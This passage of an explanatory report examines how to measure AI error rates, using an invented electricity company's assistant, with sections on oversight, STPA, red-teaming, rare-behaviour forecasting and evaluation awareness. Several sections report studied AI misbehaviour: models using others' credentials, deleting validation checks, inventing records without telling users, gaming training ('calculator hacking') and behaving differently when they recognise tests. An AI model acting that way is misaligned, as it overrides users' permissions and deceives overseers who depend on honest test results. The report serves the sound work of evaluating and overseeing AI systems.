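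The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If 35% of patients in both periods had an adenoma (an invented figure), the doctors would have found none in 19% of those patients before the introduction and 36% afterwards.

The study was an observational comparison of two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor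 of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found only this study to have direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

A larger Norwegian trial found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the uncertainty interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish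 one.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. They tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary. Training with AI could also improve skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better examinations, though they studied only six doctors.

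These findings are most relevant to what would happen if the company's assistant broke down and the clerks had to write replies themselves. They are weaker evidence about $m$, because the researchers measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not how often they catch a machine's mistakes.

### The case for the human

The clerk can notice things the assistant can't. She may know that a street flooded last night, or see why a reply about a joint account mustn't give the estranged wife's new address. In AISI's July incident, the human maintainer refused an agent's malicious code and stopped a type of failure the testers hadn't planned for, though this is only one case.

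The 2024 meta-analysis also gives some support to using people on novel cases. If the clerk is better than the assistant at unusual letters, combining the two should bring gains on those letters, even if the assistant alone would do better on routine bills. In the 2026 update, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this association may reflect other features of the experiments.

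According to EDPS, showing people real failures of a system during training can also reduce automation bias, as can asking for their own judgement before they see the machine's. For example, the clerk might write one line about what each unusual letter needs before she opens the draft. Bainbridge pointed out that training can't cover unknown faults, but operators can practise general strategies for solving problems with the information they have.

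However, people who notice a problem don't always act on it. In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. The researchers found no sign that the professionals followed a system designed to reduce bias more than one that wasn't. The professionals also tended to put their company's interests above fairness. If the electricity company rewards its clerks for keeping refunds low, they may approve a draft that wrongly denies a refund.

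### Supervision or teaming

In supervisory control, the usual arrangement, a person sets goals, monitors the machine and steps in when it goes wrong. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, call this negative control and argue that it suits foundation models poorly. Foundation models are broadly trained models, like the one behind the assistant, that people can adapt to many tasks. Their range of possible outputs is so wide that a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like, and they are bad at detecting when a task is beyond them.

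In human-machine teaming, the person and the system share the work throughout and change roles as the situation requires. Tsamados and colleagues set out four requirements for this. Both partners must have a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities. They must tell each other about changes, including malfunctions and doubts. Each must commit to a course of action when the other depends on it, and over time they must develop conventions that make their behaviour predictable. In the company's office, the assistant might ask the clerk whether the account is still joint, then use the answer to draft the reply.

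Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose measuring a person's influence by counting the points at which her answer can change the result. If a clerk can only approve or stop an AI assistant's draft, there are none, and the paper calls her role trivial monitoring. If the assistant offers three replies and she chooses one, there is one, at the end. If she and the assistant work back and forth, there may be any number. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues think this last arrangement has the greatest potential for safety, though it makes responsibility for an error harder to assign.

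The case for teaming is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested teaming mostly in laboratory simulations, often over short periods. They also consider a shared picture of the task the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet. Teaming depends on the assistant signalling when it is uncertain, and they concede that foundation models are poor at recognising their limits.

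Teaming also makes the error rate harder to break down. Under supervision, the company can mark the drafts and the replies separately to estimate $e$, $m$ and $f$. When a person and the assistant write a reply together over ten exchanges, there is no finished draft to mark, so the company can measure only the final result. A team's errors could therefore be harder to predict than a supervised assistant's, even if the team makes fewer of them.

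### Measuring the company's own joint error rate

The simplest method is to draw finished replies at random and have experienced staff mark them without seeing what the assistant wrote. This estimates $r$ directly for the current mix of letters and counts any errors the clerk introduced. To forecast what happens when the mix changes, the company also has to keep the original drafts and estimate $e$, $m$ and $f$ for each kind of letter.

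It can't infer $m$ from how often clerks accept drafts. EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed the recommendations of Viogén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The figure would be the same whether the system was right 95% of the time and officers corrected every error, or officers overruled it at random 5% of the time.

Real errors are also too rare for the company to measure $m$ precisely. Among 4,000 routine drafts, a 1% error rate gives about 40 errors, and if the clerks miss four of them, the 95% interval for $m$ runs from about 3% to 24%. The company can get more evidence by planting errors. Security services do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and the screener immediately learns whether she caught them. If the company planted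 200 wrong drafts and the clerks missed 20, the interval would narrow to between 6% and 15%. The company would have to intercept the missed drafts before they reached a customer.

Planting errors can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. If 10,000 drafts contain 100 real errors, adding 200 planted ones triples the number the clerks see, and they may read more carefully as a result. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate makes operators distrust it, which could lead the clerks to spoil more good drafts. The company should therefore also track $f$ during the test, and give clerks some letters without drafts to check whether their own skill is declining.

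The harder problem is that somebody has to invent the planted errors. A tester will think of wrong prices and forbidden refunds, which the clerks also know to look for, so a 10% miss rate on these is weak evidence of how often clerks would miss an error that neither they nor the tester had considered, such as a disclosed address. Asking a privacy officer or a bereavement counsellor to write some of the errors would widen the range. The company could also collect errors that surprised it last year and plant copies among clerks who haven't heard about them. This would measure how well clerks catch errors that were once novel, but only errors that somebody eventually discovered, which are probably easier to notice.

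## Which failures can be found before deployment?

Several methods help testers find error types that nobody has thought to list or plant, but the methods that do this best usually don't show how often the errors will happen.

### Starting from the harm

Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for harm caused by interactions between a system's parts, which failure mode analysis tends to miss. The method rests on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents happen when people or machines fail to keep a system within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI. The electricity company could apply STPA's four steps to the agent that settles complaints.

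The analysts begin with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the company wants to prevent, such as a violent man finding the wife who left him. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a letter to one person containing another person's details. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint to enforce. In this example, the agent must never reveal one customer's details to another.

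They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. A manager sets the agent's rules and its €200 payment cap. The agent controls payments, letters and the status of each case, and learns about the customer through letters and account records. The manager learns about the agent through the monthly review of closed cases. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a weakness, such as the manager hearing nothing from customers who give up and change supplier.

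In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. For each action the agent can take, they ask when it would be hazardous not to take it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

| Action | Left out | Done when it is unsafe | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay compensation | A customer in debt gets nothing | The money goes to a former partner | The agent pays before checking identity | Monthly credits continue after the fault is fixed |
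| Send a letter | The customer doesn't learn of a disconnection | The letter reveals a partner's new address | A refusal goes out before the evidence arrives | Reminders continue after the customer's death |
| Close the case | An open duplicate leads to a second payment | The customer still has no power | The case closes before the payment clears | Does not apply |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. Suppose the wife moves out and updates her address online. The database holds one address per account, and the agent is instructed to confirm the address on file in every reply. Her husband writes about a bill, and the agent emails him her new address. The database, the agent and the email service all worked as designed. The company can prevent this by storing an address for each person or by deleting the instruction.

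With STPA, people can list some errors even where they don't know the possible inputs. The company can't list its customers' letters, but it can list what the agent is able to do to a customer, and three actions with four questions each make a short table. How useful the table is depends on who fills it in. An analyst who has never dealt with separated couples might write only "the letter quotes the wrong price" in the same cell. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers general questions to prompt such analysts, such as how the system performs just outside its operating domain.

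The method also works less well as actions become more open-ended. "Send a letter" covers anything a person could write, and an agent with unrestricted internet access, like those in AISI's July incident, has no short list of actions. Barrett and colleagues restrict their framework to simple control structures and leave systems with several agents or self-modifying AI to later work.

### Known and unknown hazards

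ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't tell a white trailer from a bright sky. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that engineers who follow the standard sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous. This gives four groups, and the dangerous one contains the hazardous scenarios that the engineers don't know about.

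Engineers shrink that area by looking for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which the system falls short. When they find one, the scenario becomes known. They then improve the system or narrow its operating domain until the scenario is no longer hazardous, and retest to confirm this. They also have to test scenarios that they did not select for known dangers, for example by randomising simulations. They may stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and that reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth.

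Nobody can count the scenarios still in the unknown hazardous area, but random testing can estimate how often they would occur. Suppose the company runs 10,000 of last year's letters through the agent in a simulation (the numbers are still illustrative). Reviewers find 15 failures of nine types, and six of those types occur only once. By the Good–Turing rule, about 6 letters in every 10,000 would produce a type of failure not yet on the list. If another 10,000 letters turn up only one new type, the company has some evidence that its list is nearly complete for last year's mix of letters. The estimate leaves out any failure that the reviewers didn't recognise.

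### Searching for trouble

Random testing is slow at finding unusual combinations. Suppose the agent pays the wrong person only if the account is joint, one holder has recently died and a refund is already pending, and each condition holds independently in one letter in 20. Testers who drew letters at random would need about 8,000 on average to see the failure once. If they could tell after each letter whether it met one more condition, and kept that condition fixed while varying the rest, they would need about 20 letters per condition, or 60 in all.

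Guided searches use near misses in this way. Hodge and colleagues describe evolutionary programs that make random changes to scenarios to find harder ones. Others use reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which changes cause trouble, though this can take millions of rounds of training. Hodge and colleagues use a language model, which already has some knowledge of the world, to write scenarios for a robot from its requirements and a description of its surroundings. A second model criticises each scenario, a simulator runs it, and the program then either writes similar scenarios or tries something new. They report that this method found more edge cases and hazards than simpler generators.

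A search that is free to choose anything will often find absurd failures, such as a customer who changes her name five times in one letter. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on systems that stop aircraft colliding, addresses this by rewarding likely failures. Let $z_t$ be what the simulated surroundings do at step $t$, and $p(z_t)$ the probability of that, given what has happened so far. The search looks for

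$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(z_t)\quad\text{among runs that end in failure.}$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the best result is the most probable route to a failure. If the agent fails when a simulated customer does two things that each have a one-in-ten chance, the search will rank that route above one that needs five such things. This helps the company decide what to fix first. The result doesn't give the failure rate, because thousands of less likely routes could together account for more failures.

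In red-teaming, people or other AI systems adapt each attempt to the result of the last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that have a large computing budget and may freely change the task and its surroundings. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, and invented replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI verifies the finding and builds a fixed test for it.

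An automatic search needs a score, so somebody has to define failure before the search starts. The search will therefore find new routes to the listed error types more readily than it finds new types. Human or automated auditors can be better at finding new types if they examine everything the agent did instead of a single score, though they can overlook a disclosed address, as the clerks can.

### From a search to a rate

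If a red team breaks the agent in 40 of 1,000 attempts, that 4% is not the agent's error rate in use, because the team chose inputs likely to cause trouble. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such results can mislead in both directions. A red team can find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and it can miss common ones because it tried the wrong inputs.

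Testers can correct for the choice of cases if they know how they made it. Let $p(x)$ be the share of input $x$ in real use and $g(x)$ the probability that the search tries it, with the loss $\ell(x)$ as before. Then

$$r=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x g(x)\,\ell(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

This is the weighting that converted the invoice reader's error rate to a new mix, except that here the testers choose the unusual mix on purpose. Statisticians call it importance sampling.

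Suppose 0.2% of the letters come from joint accounts, but the company makes those letters half of a 1,000-letter test, choosing at random within each group. The agent fails on 40 of the 500 joint-account letters and none of the others. Each failure gets a weight of 0.002/0.5, or 0.004, so the estimated failure rate across all letters is 0.16/1,000, or 0.016%. With an ordinary random sample, the company would need about 250,000 letters to see 40 failures.

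The company has learned a good deal about joint accounts but little about its overall error rate, because the correction gives a precise figure only for the letters that the test emphasises. By the rule of three, 500 other letters without a failure are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%, nearly forty times the estimate.

For most searches, nobody can calculate the weights. A human red-teamer can't say how likely she was to think of a particular letter. If a language model writes the scenarios, the testers may know how likely the model was to write each one, but not how often customers write anything like it. An adaptive search changes $g$ after every attempt, so its operators have to record the probabilities as they go. As with the new tariff, weighting can't correct for letters that the search could never have produced.

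### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A developer of language models has a further problem, because its customers use a model far more often than anyone can test it. If a model does something harmful once in a million uses, the chance that 10,000 random tests contain no example is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.01}\approx 99\%.$$

If a behaviour occurs once in a million uses, the developer should expect it about 100 times in 100 million uses. The electricity company, whose agent might settle 50,000 complaints a year, would see it about once in twenty years.

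Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test. Testers usually send each query once and record only whether the model misbehaved, not how close it came. The researchers instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model would show the behaviour in response to that query. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model never produced the answer during testing. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased.

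To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, these follow one of three patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, this means that for high scores

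$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi_n\approx-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The slope $a$ is negative, so the score rises by the same amount each time $n$ becomes ten times larger.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, and if the trend follows a straight line, it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10%. A developer who saw no failures among 1,000 queries would therefore know to expect a much higher risk of failure with more queries.

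The researchers tested the method by using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of up to 90,000, at most 900 times as large. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest query, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

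The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. In many of these cases the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny, so the error matters less to a developer than missing a probability of 10%. The results were better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. The average forecast of the largest probability was off by 0.05 on these questions, although a model's choice from a list is a weak guide to what it would do as an agent.

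The method depends on the test queries coming from the same mix as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for it. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one odd query can tilt the forecast, and a small test may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. The tested deployments were much smaller than real ones, which can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also had to specify a behaviour before they could measure its probability, so the method can forecast how often a known type of error will happen at scale but can't identify new types.

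### Replaying real conversations

One method can identify types of failure and estimate their rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Because they drew the conversations at random, the share of bad replies directly forecasts the rate after release, without weighting. An automated audit of the same replies can look for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They show that the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", a new way of gaming the training process in GPT-5.1, before that model came out.

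They then compared their forecasts with what happened after release. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts based on replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of them. Forecasts based on difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7, little better than chance. This is good evidence that prompts chosen for their difficulty are a poor basis for forecasting rates.

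The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured at 35.2, a 21-fold error. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that didn't respond as the real ones would. The group calculates that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

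The electricity company could replay last year's letters in the same way, using a copy of its payment system instead of the real one. Replay won't find failures on a tariff that didn't exist last year, or very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 30 in a million.

### When a model recognises the test

All these estimates depend on the system behaving the same way in a test as in use. That is a safe assumption for the invoice reader, which cannot tell a test invoice from a real one, but it is less safe for large language models, because they can often tell when they are being tested.

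In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The area under the curve, the same measure as for the sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, against 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers scored higher than its predecessors. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models notice the difference unprompted. The scores don't measure whether a model acts on what it notices.

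*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI's newest comparison of behaviour in tests and in real use, examined whether six models respected warnings they met during long tasks. All six did worse in the test than in similar situations in real use, although a model that recognises a safety test might be expected to behave better than usual. The gap ran from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

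The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have affected their behavior more than their awareness of being tested. Infobae reports that models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly. They did so in only 22.8% of attempts where they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so part of the gap may reflect different tasks.

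Other findings, however, suggest that models can behave better when they believe they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they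 were being tested.

These results are compatible if a model adjusts to what it thinks the tester wants and sometimes guesses wrong. Error rates would then be harder to estimate, because test results could not be treated as either a best case or a worst case. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's report on its model Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit records, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of at least one frontier model because the model talked about being tested so often.

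Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 3,000 simulated complaints, which would normally put its error rate below 0.1%. If it recognised 80% of them as tests and behaved more carefully in those, only the other 600, which the company usually can't identify, are evidence about real use, and the upper bound on its error rate rises to 0.5%.

More realistic tests are more useful. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned being tested about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. OpenAI warns, however, that inconsistent responses from a simulated tool can reveal the test even when the task is real, and that a simulated environment that one generation of models takes for real may not convince the next. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help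 it choose between models. To turn a score into an error rate, a developer would have to know the gap between that model's results in testing and in real use, which it can measure only after people start using the model. The gaps for earlier models are a rough guide at best, since the largest of the six was nearly four times the smallest.

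## Can the error rate on unfamiliar inputs be predicted?

To forecast how many errors unfamiliar letters will cause, the electricity company needs to know how many such letters will arrive and how often its systems will get them wrong. It can estimate the number of unfamiliar letters fairly well while the mix of letters is stable, but the error rate is much harder to predict.

### How often new kinds of letter will arrive

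The company can estimate the share of future cases that will be of new kinds with the Good–Turing rule, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. The estimate is $N_1/n$, where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of cases. Suppose clerks sort 10,000 requests into kinds and find 120 kinds with a single request each. About 1.2% of future requests should then belong to kinds that the sample doesn't contain.

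To see why this works, suppose the requests arrived in random order. The last one was new when it arrived only if no other request in the sample is of the same kind, which is true of 120 of the 10,000. Each request was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new is 1.2%, and the next request should have nearly the same chance of being new. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all requests, the average value of $N_1/n$ is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, and the average share of the missing kinds is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$, which differs only in the exponent. The company doesn't have to know how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

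The estimate depends on how finely the clerks sort requests. They could make every request count as new by treating each wording as a separate kind, or none by filing everything under "complaint". They should separate requests that need different replies, but with free text they may not recognise all of those differences. For example, a letter about a joint account after a separation would look like an ordinary billing letter to a clerk who had never considered that a reply could disclose one partner's address to the other, so she wouldn't count it as new.

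The next requests must also come from the same mix as the sample. The company can check this on old data by making the estimate from January to June requests and counting the new kinds in July to December. If it predicted 1.2% and found 4%, the mix isn't stable enough for the estimate to be useful. Even a correct estimate doesn't show how often the system errs on the new kinds.

### Estimating errors without marking the new cases

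Clerks could estimate the error rate by marking a sample of the new letters, but this takes time, and they may not know the right answers yet. Several methods try to estimate it using only marked old cases and unmarked new ones. Most were designed for classifiers, such as one the company might use to identify letters about billing.

A classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer, so the simplest method is to average those confidences. If the average on the new letters is 90%, the predicted error rate is 10%. But many models are overconfident. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that on newly collected versions of the ImageNet pictures, this method's estimate of accuracy was off by 18 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the model on familiar pictures, so that its confidence matched its accuracy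 there, reduced the gap to 6 points.

Their own method, average thresholded confidence, instead uses the test letters to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier gets 10% of the test letters wrong, the tester picks the threshold that puts exactly 10% of them below it. She then measures the share of new letters that fall below the same threshold. If 25% do, she predicts an error rate of 25% on the new letters.

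The test letters below the threshold aren't necessarily the ones the classifier got wrong. It classified some of them correctly but with low confidence, and it misclassified an equal number above the threshold. The prediction for the new letters is correct only if these two groups are also equal in size among the new letters. Suppose the company launches a boiler insurance called "Fixed Price Plus", and the classifier confidently files 500 of 10,000 letters under billing because of the name. None of these errors falls below the threshold, so if nothing else has changed, the predicted error rate is five percentage points too low.

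The developers can also predict the error rate by training two copies of the classifier with different random seeds and counting how often they disagree on new cases. If they disagree on 12% of the new letters, the predicted error rate is 12%. This method doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but it misses mistakes that both copies make. If two copies of the skin-lesion program had both learned to rely on doctors' ink marks, for example, they would make the same wrong diagnoses.

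Garg and colleagues compared these methods on collections of images and texts. The table shows some of the average gaps, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy after recalibration on familiar data.

| New cases | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected pictures | 0.8 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 5.7 | 12.8 |
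| Amazon product reviews | 1.6 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 4.2 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new kinds | 11.4 | 23.5 | 26.1 |
| Objects, familiar kinds | 10.3 | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| Objects, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.6 | 29.9 |

Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but its estimates were much less accurate on new kinds of input, where they were off by 11 to 18 points on average. In those tests, a model might have learned to recognise dogs from some breeds and then have to recognise dogs of other breeds. The company has a similar problem with letters of kinds it has never tested. The models were small by today's standards, so newer ones may give different results.

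Adjusting a prediction method using data from past changes in the inputs helps only partly. Garg and colleagues adjusted another method, which predicts the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence, using labeled images of familiar kinds under changed conditions. On new kinds of living things, the adjustment reduced the average error of the method's accuracy predictions from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points. Thresholded confidence had an average error of 10.2 points without any such adjustment.

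Misjudging the error rate on new kinds of letters by 18 points shifts the forecast of the overall error rate by about 0.2 points if they make up 1.2% of all letters, and by 1.8 points if they make up 10%.

Better methods can reduce these errors, but none can work for every kind of change. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, even complete knowledge of the old cases and the new inputs doesn't determine the accuracy on the new cases. For example, suppose a classifier labels a letter as a billing complaint whenever it mentions a price. Last year half the letters were billing complaints. A price appeared in 90% of those complaints and 30% of the other letters, so the classifier was wrong 20% of the time. This year 84% of letters mention a price, up from 60%.

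One explanation is that billing complaints have risen to 90% of letters, while customers write each kind of letter as they did before. The error rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%. Another is that people mention prices more often, but a letter that mentions one is as likely as before to be a billing complaint. Last year 25% of the letters with a price weren't billing complaints, and 12.5% of those without a price were. The error rate is then 0.84 × 25% + 0.16 × 12.5%, or 23%. If the mention of a price is all the classifier uses, the unmarked letters look the same in both cases, so a method that correctly predicts 12% in the first case must be wrong in the second. The company might know which explanation is right, for example because it has just raised its prices, but it can't learn this from the confidence scores.

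The drafting assistant's error rate is harder to predict than the classifier's because the assistant writes whole replies. The company would first need a single score for the assistant's confidence in each reply, and clerks would have to agree on which replies count as errors.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first will succeed. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described such predictors in 2022 and called them assessors. An assessor that learns from the wording of questions may pick up patterns that hold only for the tests it was trained on. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each question by the abilities it demands.

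They wrote 18 rubrics for features such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or above. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth score describes how hard it is to guess the answer.

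The same scales describe the tested model's abilities. Its ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 scores.

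They tested it on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared it with an assessor that used a numerical summary of the words in each question, and with a language model trained to predict success from the full text. In the hardest tests, they left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data. The table gives the area under the curve, which is the chance that the assessor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. This is averaged over the models, with more weight for the accurate ones. The numbers in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap in percentage points between the predicted and actual success rates.

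| Questions | Demand scores | Summary of words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand scores only matched the trained language model, but they needed just four seconds of training on a laptop processor for each model under test, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor. They had an advantage on new tasks and new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the summary of words did slightly worse than guessing.

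This is some of the best evidence that people can predict errors on unfamiliar inputs. An assessor's predicted overall success rate can't be further from the real one than its calibration error, so across the new benchmarks it was within about four percentage points on average. The assessors were worse at predicting which questions a model would fail. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, was one of the harder ones to predict on new benchmarks. Its area under the curve fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to gaps in the combinations of demands that the training questions covered and to a shortage of very hard questions. They expect better coverage to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones, but they haven't shown this.

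*Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's area under the curve on familiar tasks, and the figure for new tasks is 0.85. Area under the curve is not the share of correct predictions. A forecaster who always predicted success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time.

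The electricity company would have trouble using this method for its letters. Its assistant errs on only a few per cent of them, so a prediction that could be four points off would help little in deciding whether to buy a safeguard. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions tested the understanding of other people's minds and feelings at all, and a reply to a bereaved customer depends heavily on that understanding. The language model that rates the letters could also miss the sentence about the death for the same reason as the assistant, and it would then rate the letter as easy.

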